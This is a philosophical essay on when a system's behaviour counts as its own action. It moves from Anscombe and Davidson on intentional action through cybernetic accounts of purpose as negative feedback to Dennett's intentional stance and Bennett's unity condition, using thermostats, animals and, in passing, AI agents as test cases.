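# Necessary conditions for a system's actions to count as its own

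## Doing, happening and being the author

A person who raises her arm does something, but if her arm goes up because a doctor lifts it or a muscle spasms, something happens to her, even if the arm travels exactly the same path. The philosophy of action studies this difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its classic form when he asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, note that philosophers dispute how to read him. Some look for an extra ingredient, usually a mental cause, that makes the arm's movement an action. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* warns against taking that step too quickly, since Wittgenstein's question may be rhetorical.

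The difference matters for more than human beings. When a thermostat detects that a room is cold and switches on a heater, or a committee turns down an application, we can ask whether it did this and, if so, whether the action was its own. A system is anything that has parts that work together and can be distinguished from its surroundings, such as a device, an organism, a person, a group or a program. An action is something a system does, as opposed to something that merely happens in it or to it. An agent is a system that can act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Authorship is the relation between a system and an action that is its own.

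Being active is not enough for action in this sense. A fire burning a log is active and the log is passive, but Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum observe that ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle also separates human action from what other animals do. Philosophers have mostly studied human action, and the standard vocabulary comes from that work.

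### Intentional under a description

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. A man who killed someone because the victim had killed his father has such a reason. A man who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump can explain what happened, but he has no reason to offer. The question does not apply at all if the person can honestly reply, "I was not aware I was doing that".

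That reply introduces the idea that an action can be intentional under one description but not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* includes an extract with her example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He is performing one action, which is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

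The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) turned this observation into a test of agency in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. A person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what she did under which she did it intentionally. Suppose a woman spills her coffee. If she does it on purpose, she is the agent. If she empties the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, she does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still her action because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which she did intentionally. If somebody jiggles her hand, it is still correct English to say that she spilled the coffee, but she is not the agent, because no description of the event makes it something she did intentionally.

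It follows that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, but it is an action however one describes it. If a naval officer torpedoes a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, even though he did not intend to sink that ship. The test also covers mistakes. Strictly speaking, nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but misreading a sign is a way of reading it, and the reading is intentional, so the misreading is an action.

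The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits this view to both Anscombe and Davidson. They share its core idea, that a single event can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them, but Anscombe did not accept the test as a definition of action. Davidson wanted to exclude tripping over the edge of a carpet, but Anscombe (2005) complained in *Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'* that the test may count it as an action, since every part of a walk across a room may be intentional under the description "crossing the room". The test also seemed to her to miss omissions, which she thought are often actions.

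Davidson had a reasonable answer about the carpet. The walking causes the tripping but is a separate event, so the walking can be intentional even if the tripping merely happens. Omissions are harder for him to explain. A person who carelessly sleeps when she should be at work has, on Anscombe's view, voluntarily omitted something, yet it is hard to identify any event that she intended under some description. Aucouturier (2022), in *Human action*, traces the disagreement to their different aims. Davidson wanted to sort events into actions and non-actions, while Anscombe thought that no such sorting would capture what interests us. The 1998 article *Agents and Their Actions* goes further and argues that some human actions are intentional under no description and that some agents are inanimate.

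For people, then, the test gives the right result in most cases and a doubtful one in borderline cases. It is much less helpful for bacteria. If a bacterium has no intentions, the test implies that it has no actions, regardless of what it does. Pacherie (2026) objects more generally in *Agency* that a theory starting from human intentional action has difficulty giving any positive account of simpler kinds of action.

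Davidson's 1963 account of what makes an action intentional became the causal theory of action. Suppose a woman wants light in a room and believes that flipping the switch will produce it. Davidson calls such a pair, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, the primary reason for the action, and he holds that it also causes the action. On the causal theory, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, which excludes flukes known as deviant causal chains. If the light also warns a burglar she knows nothing about, she did not alert him intentionally, but alerting him is still something she did, because it is the same event as her turning on the light. Davidson's main argument for bringing in causes is that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that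 reason. The woman may have a book to read but flip the switch only to look for her keys. The causal theorist can distinguish the two reasons by saying that only the second caused her to flip the switch. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later versions mostly replaced the pair of belief and desire with intentions, which also guide a movement once it is under way.

For Davidson, causation explains how a person can be the agent of an action's results. A poisoner is the agent of a death because something else he did, putting poison in a grapefruit, caused it. But the series has to start with an action that he does not perform by performing another, typically a movement of his body, and causation cannot explain in the same way why that movement is his. In the introduction to the collection, Davidson admits that his essay on agency does not provide the analysis that was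 its main aim.

### Three readings of "the system authored it"

In the weak sense of authorship, a system is the author of what it does, as opposed to what merely happens to it. Davidson uses the word this way when he writes that to say a man blundered, or insulted his uncle, is to make him the author of those events. The woman who emptied her cup of coffee believing it held tea is the author of the spill in this sense, though we learn almost nothing about her from the fact that she spilled it.

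On the middle reading, the action expresses what the system as a whole stands for. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes such actions as expressing who the agent is and where she stands on questions of value. Philosophers disagree about what in a person determines where she stands. Many favour her considered judgements about what is worth doing. Chandra Sripada favours what she cares about, partly because this makes it easier to explain how people can be responsible for actions that are spontaneous, weak-willed or out of character. A man who drops his shopping to catch a stranger's falling child acts without deliberating, yet his action reveals a great deal about him. The Brains Blog's *Which actions?* (2025) similarly holds that skilled and emotional actions are just as self-involving as deliberate ones.

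The strong reading requires that the system governed the action through its own endorsement. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, which held that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them, and can want to have a desire and want it to move them to act. Michael Bratman has since appealed to a person's standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons to explain this kind of governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether Frankfurt meant to replace the causal theory or add to it.

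Anything that has an author in the strong sense also has one in the weak sense. It may not always have one in the middle sense, since a person can govern her conduct by a policy that she adopted last week and has never much cared about. The literature often doesn't distinguish the middle sense from the strong one. Susan Wolf, for example, groups several theories as "Real Self" views, on which a responsible person can govern her behaviour by her will and her will by her values. These views combine expression with government. The two usually occur together in people, which is perhaps why philosophers have felt little need to separate them, but they may not occur together in a spider or a committee.

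Some disputes about simple systems are about what a word means. An engineer says that the thermostat turned on the heater, and a philosopher replies that a thermostat isn't the author of anything. If the engineer means the weak reading and the philosopher the strong one, both may be right.

### Authorship and blame

A person can be the author of a bad action without deserving blame for it. Gary Watson drew the relevant distinction in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to Wolf. Conduct is attributable to a person, in Watson's sense, when it comes from her values and so shows something about her basic moral outlook. We appraise a colleague on this basis when we call his conduct shoddy. Holding him accountable goes further, because it involves making a demand of him and responding adversely when he fails to meet it.

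Attributability and accountability have different conditions. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on Watson's paper, quotes his description of the link between behaviour and the real self as "executive and expressive", and not just causal. Attributability requires this link. Accountability involves sanctions, which Watson considers unfair unless people have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Control therefore matters to accountability in a way it does not to attributability.

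Wolf's character JoJo shows how the two can separate. JoJo, a dictator's son, grows up to imprison and torture his subjects as his father did, and he is entirely content with the desires that move him to do it. The cruelty is his on any of the three readings. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, who hold that attributability is enough for blame and that a bad upbringing does not excuse. Both sides can accept that JoJo is the author of what he does, because they disagree only about what blame requires.

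The gap is wider still on the weak reading. If someone flips a switch that causes an explosion she had no reason to expect, she did set it off, but it would be odd to blame her. The middle reading is the closest to Watson's attributability. Attributability is different from attribution, which means assigning a movement to the whole system as its doer, rather than to a part of it or to an outside force.

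### How to test a proposed condition

A necessary condition for authorship is one that every author meets, and a sufficient condition is one that only authors meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Penelope, who remembers giving a lecture. The lecture must have taken place in the past for her to remember it, but that is not sufficient, because she might have forgotten it.

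One can show that a condition is not necessary for authorship by finding a clear author that lacks it, and that it is not sufficient by finding something that meets it but is clearly not an author. Anscombe raised both kinds of objection to Davidson, using the tripping case against sufficiency and the omissions against necessity.

The best-known test of a necessary condition in this area concerns moral responsibility. Many philosophers had assumed that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In 1969 Frankfurt imagined that Jones is considering some action and that Black, who wants him to perform it, can interfere with his deliberation if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones performs the action on his own, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, so the ability to do otherwise is not necessary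 for responsibility.

Carl Ginet and David Widerker replied with a dilemma about how Black knows what Jones is going to do. If Black sees a sign of something that causally guarantees Jones's action, then those who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, then perhaps Jones could have done otherwise. Defenders of a necessary condition can nearly always try one of these two moves, denying either that the system in the example is clearly an author or that it lacks the condition. Both moves are easier with organisms and machines than with Jones, because people already disagree about which of them are authors.

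A cat stalking a bird presumably does not reflect on its motives. If the cat is an author in the weak sense, reflection is not necessary for weak authorship, though it may still be necessary for strong authorship. Calling a condition necessary is therefore not very informative without specifying which of the three readings it is necessary for.

Shaffer's more radical worry, in *The Problem of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and Conceptual Analysis*, is that nobody has an adequate account of what necessary and sufficient conditions are. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete definition of authorship, but less serious for someone who is only testing one condition against one difficult example.

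Seven examples are useful here. Each can be compared with an ordinary adult who turns on a light for a reason and is clearly the action's author.

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on a heater when the room is too cold.
- A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar.
- A spider builds a web and waits in it for prey.
- A person with a tremor has a hand that shakes although she is trying to hold it still.
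- An unwilling addict takes a drug because of a craving that he wishes did not move him.
- A committee reaches decisions by vote, including some that few of its members would have made alone.
- An AI agent is an AI system, today usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser.

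## Feedback control and the claim that it amounts to purpose

Feedback control means using the measured difference between a system's present state and a target state to choose an output that reduces the difference. A household thermostat is a simple example. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the device compares the reading with the target temperature, called the set point. The difference between the two is the error. If the room is too cold by a certain amount, a switch closes and the heater comes on. The warmer air changes the sensor's reading, and the device compares again. The feedback is negative because the output works against the error. *The Things We Do* describes an ancient water clock in which Ktesibios kept the water at a constant level in much the same way as a modern flush toilet does.

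Suppose a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heater on at 66 and off at 70. Between those temperatures the heater stays as it was, so at 68 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room reached last. Without the gap, the heater would switch on and off in quick succession.

Suppose also that the heater adds 15 degrees an hour and that on a mild evening the room loses 3. (Real rooms lose heat faster when they are warmer, but a constant rate is close enough over four degrees.) With the heater off, the room cools from 70 to 66 in 80 minutes, and the switch closes. The room then gains a net 12 degrees an hour, so it returns to 70 in 20 minutes, and the switch opens. The heater runs for 20 minutes in every 100.

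Later the evening turns cold and the room loses 6 degrees an hour. It now takes 40 minutes to cool and about 27 to warm, so the heater is on 40% of the time. Then somebody opens a window, and the loss doubles to 12 degrees an hour. The room cools in 20 minutes and needs 80 to recover, so the heater is on 80% of the time. The thermostat has no part that detects windows or weather, but it compensates for both because both change the temperature at the sensor. But if the window is wide open and the room loses 18 degrees an hour, the heater stays on and the room gets colder anyway.

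If the sensor breaks and sticks at 72, the switch stays open and the room cools to the outside temperature. If it sticks at 60, the heater never turns off. In both cases the switch still responds correctly to the reading, but the heater no longer affects the reading, so there is no loop.

On the mild evening, a timer that runs an identical heater for 20 minutes in every 100 switches it on and off at the same times as the thermostat. On the cold evening, the timed heater adds 5 degrees in each cycle while the room loses 10, so the room gets 5 degrees colder each cycle. Someone who watched the two heaters only on the mild evening could not tell which had the thermostat until the weather changed or she opened a window.

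### Purpose as negative feedback

The claim that a loop of this kind amounts to purpose came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They also wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which Pickering traces to this work in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms.

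Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs. They define behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself is the source of the energy, and passive if it is not, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Active behaviour that we do not interpret this way is purposeless, or random.

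Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for anything the frog does to redirect it. Teleological behaviour can also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to.

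Their argument starts from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects the goal, not the particular muscle contractions that will achieve it. They regard the purpose of such an act as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They then argue that nothing can attain a goal unless signals from the goal direct it at some time. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism uses such signals to steer, and they call it intrinsically purposeful. They don't say the same of a clock, because its movement has no final condition to reach, or of a gun, because it can fire at random. Finally, they argue that nobody had found a qualitative difference between organisms and machines that would require different methods for studying them. They conclude that one classification fits both, and that teleological behaviour is "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative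 feed-back".

Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a future state the cause of a present one. A feedback loop does not require this. A thermostat's switch closes because the room is at 66 degrees now and because of how someone has set the device, not because the room will reach 70 in 20 minutes. Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and called purposefulness independent of causality. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this unnecessarily radical. He prefers to read them as thinking that purposes belong to the study of outward behaviour and causes to the study of internal structure.

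Their best evidence is medical. A machine that steers by feedback can overshoot its target, correct too far the other way and swing more and more widely until it misses. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients had the same trouble, and Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, a well-known condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum. A patient with it may show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when she lifts a glass of water, her hand swings more and more as it nears her mouth, and the water spills. The resemblance suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

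That is good evidence that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, but it doesn't show that having a purpose consists in using feedback. The patient is a reason to doubt that it does, because she intends to drink just as a healthy person does, even though her control over the movement has failed. The final step of the argument is also partly a definition, since Rosenblueth and colleagues say they are restricting the word "teleological" to make it more precise. Someone can agree that the torpedo is teleological in their sense and still deny that it has a purpose in the sense that the patient does.

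The essay says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it describes the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that "feedback" changes meaning between the two claims, since the strike needs a signal from the prey to start it but none to guide it. If so, feedback during a movement is not necessary for action. A person who flicks a light switch, for example, may well finish before she could correct the movement.

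The thermostat fits the scheme less neatly than the torpedo. A torpedo receives signals from its target, but the thermostat receives none from 68 degrees, which is only a setting on the device. The thermostat also supplies none of the heat. It controls energy that remains outside it, so its behaviour is passive by the 1943 definition, like the soaring of a bird. Its behaviour counts as active only if we treat the thermostat and the heater as a single system.

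### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that a static object would exhibit "behaviour" as long as the things around it were moving. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the essay never defines. Taylor takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and almost any process ends with one thing in some relationship to another.

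Hayles (1999) describes two of Taylor's counterexamples in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation in time with an event. A submarine that follows a boat because a cable connects them keeps a definite correlation in space with an object. Neither has the purpose that the definition seems to give it. On Hayles's reading, Taylor wanted to show that either the word "purpose" had become so broad that it could apply to any behaviour, or human observers were reading their own purposes into the machine.

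The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's critique, a reply and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their original paper. According to Hayles, they dismissed merely verbal analysis as "trivial and barren" and answered that the clock and the submarine are easy to distinguish from true servomechanisms, machines that correct themselves by negative feedback.

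This answers the two examples, at least for teleological behaviour. But Hayles notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener had to discuss the mechanisms inside to explain how the submarine differs from a torpedo, and the original essay had deliberately left those mechanisms out. Taylor did not press the point in his rejoinder. He argued again that someone who relies only on external observation cannot reliably distinguish purpose from chance.

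Hayles is right about an observer who only watches, but an experimenter can learn more without opening the device. If she jams the signal the torpedo steers by, it will lose the ship, whereas the submarine will follow the boat until the cable breaks. If she repairs the clock and sets it an hour slow, it will not speed up to stop at midnight. Opening the window distinguished the thermostat from the timer in the same way. Whether a device corrects for disturbances is therefore an objective matter, which an experimenter can often settle from outside. Taylor's suspicion about observers still stands, however, because such experiments identify the quantity a device corrects but do not establish whether correcting a quantity is the same as having a purpose.

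The reply also widened the class of purposeful things. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This would solve the thermostat's problem about energy, but it seems to make the class too wide. A compass needle swings to north much as a pendulum comes to rest, and few people would say a pendulum has a purpose.

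### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to distinguish seeking a goal from merely settling into a position. Ernest Nagel (1977) used two marks, plasticity and persistence, which Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). A system has plasticity if it can reach the goal from several starting points and by different paths. It has persistence if it keeps to the goal by adjusting internally to compensate for outside disturbances. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at 90%.

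A ball in a bowl appears to have both marks. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, and if someone pushes it up the side it rolls back. If the system is the ball and the bowl together, it also seems to compensate for the push, because the side gets steeper further from the bottom and gravity pulls the ball back harder along the slope. The objection that nothing inside the ball adjusts seems to apply only if the system is the ball alone.

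Nagel therefore added a requirement, orthogonality, to exclude the results of simple physical law. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure. One reading is that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. A room can get cold without being reheated if the homeowner disconnects the heater, but the position of a ball in a bowl can't be separated from the force that returns it to the bottom.

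A homing missile meets all three requirements. It can reach an aircraft from the west or from the south, and if a gust of wind or a turn by the aircraft puts it off course, its fins move to bring it back. If someone cuts the wire between its seeker and its fins, it can still go off course, but the fins no longer correct it. Its plasticity has limits, since a missile that simply steers towards its target will not fly round a mountain to reach it.

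The thermostat passes the test of persistence, within the limits of its heater's power, and someone can disconnect its parts as easily as the missile's. Plasticity comes in degrees, and a thermostat has about as little of it as a device can have and still count. It can bring the room to the right temperature from 50 degrees or from 60, but always by the same means, and when the room is at 85 it can only leave the heater off. A person who is cold, by contrast, can light a fire, put on a coat or shut the window.

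The ball example lends some support to Okasha's doubts. Nagel excluded the ball because he thought it should not count as goal-directed, and Okasha observes that both Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr assumed they already knew which things were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those cases. The alternative is that people project goals onto nature. Mayr and Nagel also disagreed about the definition. Mayr held that a goal-directed process requires an evolved program to start and guide it, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel replied that this definition would count the knee reflex as goal-directed.

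Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, distinguishes a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest on the grounds that finding grubs is good for the woodpecker, while coming to rest does nothing for the pendulum. This explains more naturally than orthogonality why the ball should not count, but it also threatens to exclude the missile and the thermostat, since a warm room, for example, is good for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat.

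### Correcting an error and doing something

Feedback does make the thermostat sensitive to error, unlike a timer. The device corrects towards a particular state, and its output depends on how far the room is from that state. This allows a rough counterpart to the difference between raising an arm and having it lifted. If the switch closes because the room has cooled to 66 degrees, the device's own comparison causes it to close. If a child pushes the contacts together with a pencil, the switch closes in the same way, but the comparison plays no part.

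The state the device is correcting towards is less clear. If someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor, the reading stays high, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, although every part is working. The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, which controls the room's temperature only while the two temperatures match. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* similarly describes living things as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. We say that the thermostat's goal is a warm room because we bought it for that purpose, which is the kind of borrowed purpose that Taylor suspected.

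The feedback loop also doesn't explain where its set point comes from. *The Things We Do* criticizes the theory of feedback for leaving the source of a system's purpose unclear, and the index of Wiener's book *Cybernetics* mentions purpose only in the entry for "purpose tremor". A thermostat's set point of 68 degrees comes from whoever turned the dial. Philosophers call this a derived goal, one that a system has only because a maker or user gave it. They also disagree about whether describing a thermostat in terms of goals adds anything. Daniel Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as having simple beliefs and desires, while Jonathan Bennett objects that a single mechanism already explains everything it does.

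Even if a system has a goal of its own, it may not be acting. The regulation of water in the blood is persistent and plastic, and nobody set its target. Yet a woman does not keep her blood at 90% water the way she keeps a glass steady. The regulation continues while she sleeps, and most people would say that it happens in her and is not something she does. Okasha makes a related point about how we talk about goals. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, we can also say that this is the swallow's goal, but we cannot in general attribute the goal of an internal process to the whole organism.

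A defender of the thermostat can reply that the loop is nearly all there is to the device, not a minor process inside it, so if the loop turns on the heater, the thermostat does. But our reason for denying that the woman regulates her blood is that she plainly does other things, such as lifting a glass, and a thermostat does nothing else that we could compare with its switching.

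## When a goal-based explanation of a machine is justified

An engineer can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning goals. For example, the switch closed because the temperature at the sensor fell to 66 degrees. But people and animals are physical systems too, and presumably each of their movements also has a detailed physical explanation. That doesn't rule out an explanation by goals, since a person can still go to the kitchen because she wants a glass of water. We therefore need another way to decide which systems have beliefs and desires that explain what they do, because on the causal theory of action only those systems can act.

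### Beliefs for thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when the ascription helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

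McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and says he defends doing so partly as a provocation. But he sets standards for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change with what the machine observes, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, which means we should ascribe none to a stone.

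Talk of beliefs is more useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water temperature. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. A large computer system may refuse to run someone's program because it "believes" that he has used up his quota, and a technician can often check this with very little knowledge of how the system works.

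He also suggests that a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This criterion excludes the case of the child who pushes the thermostat's contacts together with a pencil, since the switch would have closed whatever the setting. But it seems to include the thermostat's ordinary switching, because turning the dial from 68 to 72 changes when the heater comes on. However, the criterion can't show that the thermostat has intentions, because applying it already assumes that the thermostat has some.

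### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals.

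Predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if it sees that it would lose a rook, and even on clams. It works a little on lightning, which an electrician once told Dennett "always wants to find the best way to ground". Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

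Dennett holds that the intentional stance must give us predictive power that we didn't already have. Without this requirement, anything would qualify for a goal-based explanation. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett rejects this explanation because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs to fit.

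A thermostat is a harder case, because an engineer who understands it gains no predictive power from attributing goals to it either. If that disqualified the thermostat, people might be disqualified too, given an observer clever enough to predict them without attributing goals. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's example of Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

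Dennett accepts that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Its states are about the temperature of a room only because someone has attached it to a temperature sensor and a boiler.

Suppose we give a thermostat more connections to the world. An eye lets it detect people huddling and shivering, and an ear lets people tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other places where the device would work. Eventually we can hardly imagine another place for it, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He thinks there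 is "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to such a system, or to us.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, agrees that we can learn something from treating a thermostat as if it had goals, but he thinks the resulting account is false. He asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations, since they rest on wider principles and allow greater precision. He answers that a goal can group episodes that have nothing else in common. If we used goals only because we didn't know the chemistry, beliefs and desires would be a stopgap.

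He turns this into a requirement, the unity condition. A system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets both of these conditions:

- A single goal-based account covers the class. There is one kind of goal, G, such that on each occasion the system behaved as it did because it thought that this was the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

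The thermostat fails on the second point. "It does what it can to keep the room near 68" covers the same behaviour as "its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70", and we can explain why the switch does this without treating 68 as a goal. Bennett holds that when the two accounts match in this way, we should prefer the mechanistic one.

On the other side, McCarthy pointed out that the same few beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms. But the unity condition is about the behaviour of one system, and differences between thermostats don't give any one of them a second way to warm a room.

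A chameleon that shoots out its tongue and catches a fly seems to want the fly. Suppose we discover that one fairly simple mechanism links the fly's distance and direction to the movement of the tongue. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this reaction as evidence for his condition.

An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig, swim or keep still, depending on what it sees, smells and hears. Each episode has its own physiological explanation, but it is hard to believe that one such explanation covers every search for food and nothing else. Someone who knows that the animal wants food can also predict that it will go after a rabbit, without knowing which muscles it will use.

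### Sensory and evidential kinds

The condition depends on what counts as a single mechanistic generalisation. For Bennett, such a generalisation links inputs of one sensory kind, such as a particular smell, to outputs of one motor kind, such as a particular movement of the tongue. "Evidence that there is food to be had" is an evidential kind. A rustle in the grass, a footprint and a smell may all be evidence of this kind without resembling each other. Similarly, digging and pouncing may have nothing in common except that they are likely to lead to food.

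Inputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters count as one kind, so the chameleon still has a single mechanism even though flies appear at different distances. For the same reason, a goal-based explanation of a simple homing missile is probably not justified. The missile can approach an aircraft from many directions, but one rule relates the target's direction to the angle of the fins.

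Inputs should be classified by what the animal detects, which may differ from what we notice. We might think that an animal responds to many kinds of evidence that another animal is frightened, when it detects the same smell every time. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a simpler case, an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Its behaviour gives us no reason to say that it wants food. The same would be true of a bacterium that only responded to one sugar with one kind of movement.

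Animals also make mistakes, so we can't require that food really be available each time. Bennett therefore compares each situation with others that would seem similar to an animal with those senses, and in which it could get food. The animal should move in a way that would probably succeed in those other situations.

Dennett's enriched thermostat would have a good chance of passing this test. It can respond to a shivering guest, a spoken complaint or the fact that it is December in Winnipeg, which have little in common except as evidence that the room is cold. Its responses, such as buying fuel and checking the weather stripping, are also different kinds of movement. Bennett and Dennett might well agree about this machine, because Bennett also thinks that talk of goals can be more or less justified. The justification is clear when a pattern involves thousands of mechanisms and weak when it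 involves only a few. He only adds that for some things, such as ordinary thermostats, talk of goals is not justified at all.

The same method can help decide which goal an animal has. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It may want the other monkeys to believe that there is a leopard, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If it sometimes cries when they are all in trees already, this might suggest that it wants them to have the belief, but a simpler description still fits every case, which is that the cry makes the others climb a tree or stay in one. Bennett would credit the monkey with the goal of producing a belief only if no simpler description covered the cases, and he doubts that any nonhuman animal will ever meet this standard.

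### Objections to the condition

Davidson thought the condition implied that an animal could lose its beliefs and desires because somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that this misunderstands the condition, which depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. If we find one in the chameleon, we were wrong all along to attribute beliefs and desires to it.

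The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be catching them intentionally. Bennett answers two readings of this objection. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he doesn't find it at all obvious that it has thoughts about flies. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, it may well have such thoughts, but it also satisfies the condition, because variety in the inputs is enough. This reply seems right, since a person who could move only one finger might still press a button for any number of reasons.

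A more practical objection is that we know too little about nervous systems to be confident, for any animal, that no single mechanism produces its behaviour. Bennett thinks the variety we can observe is enough evidence. An animal that runs, digs, leaps and keeps quiet in response to several kinds of sight, smell and sound uses many different muscles, and some of the same muscles in different ways. We can reasonably infer that no one mechanism is responsible.

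### Many mechanisms and coincidence

The unity condition might also be too easy to satisfy. A house might have a thermostat that controls the heater, a spring that closes the front door and a timer that lowers the blinds at dusk. All three help to keep the house warm, and no single mechanism covers them. But if the owner bought the spring because of fire regulations and the blinds for privacy, it would be a coincidence that the three devices keep the house warm, and it would be odd to say that the door closes because the house wants to be warm.

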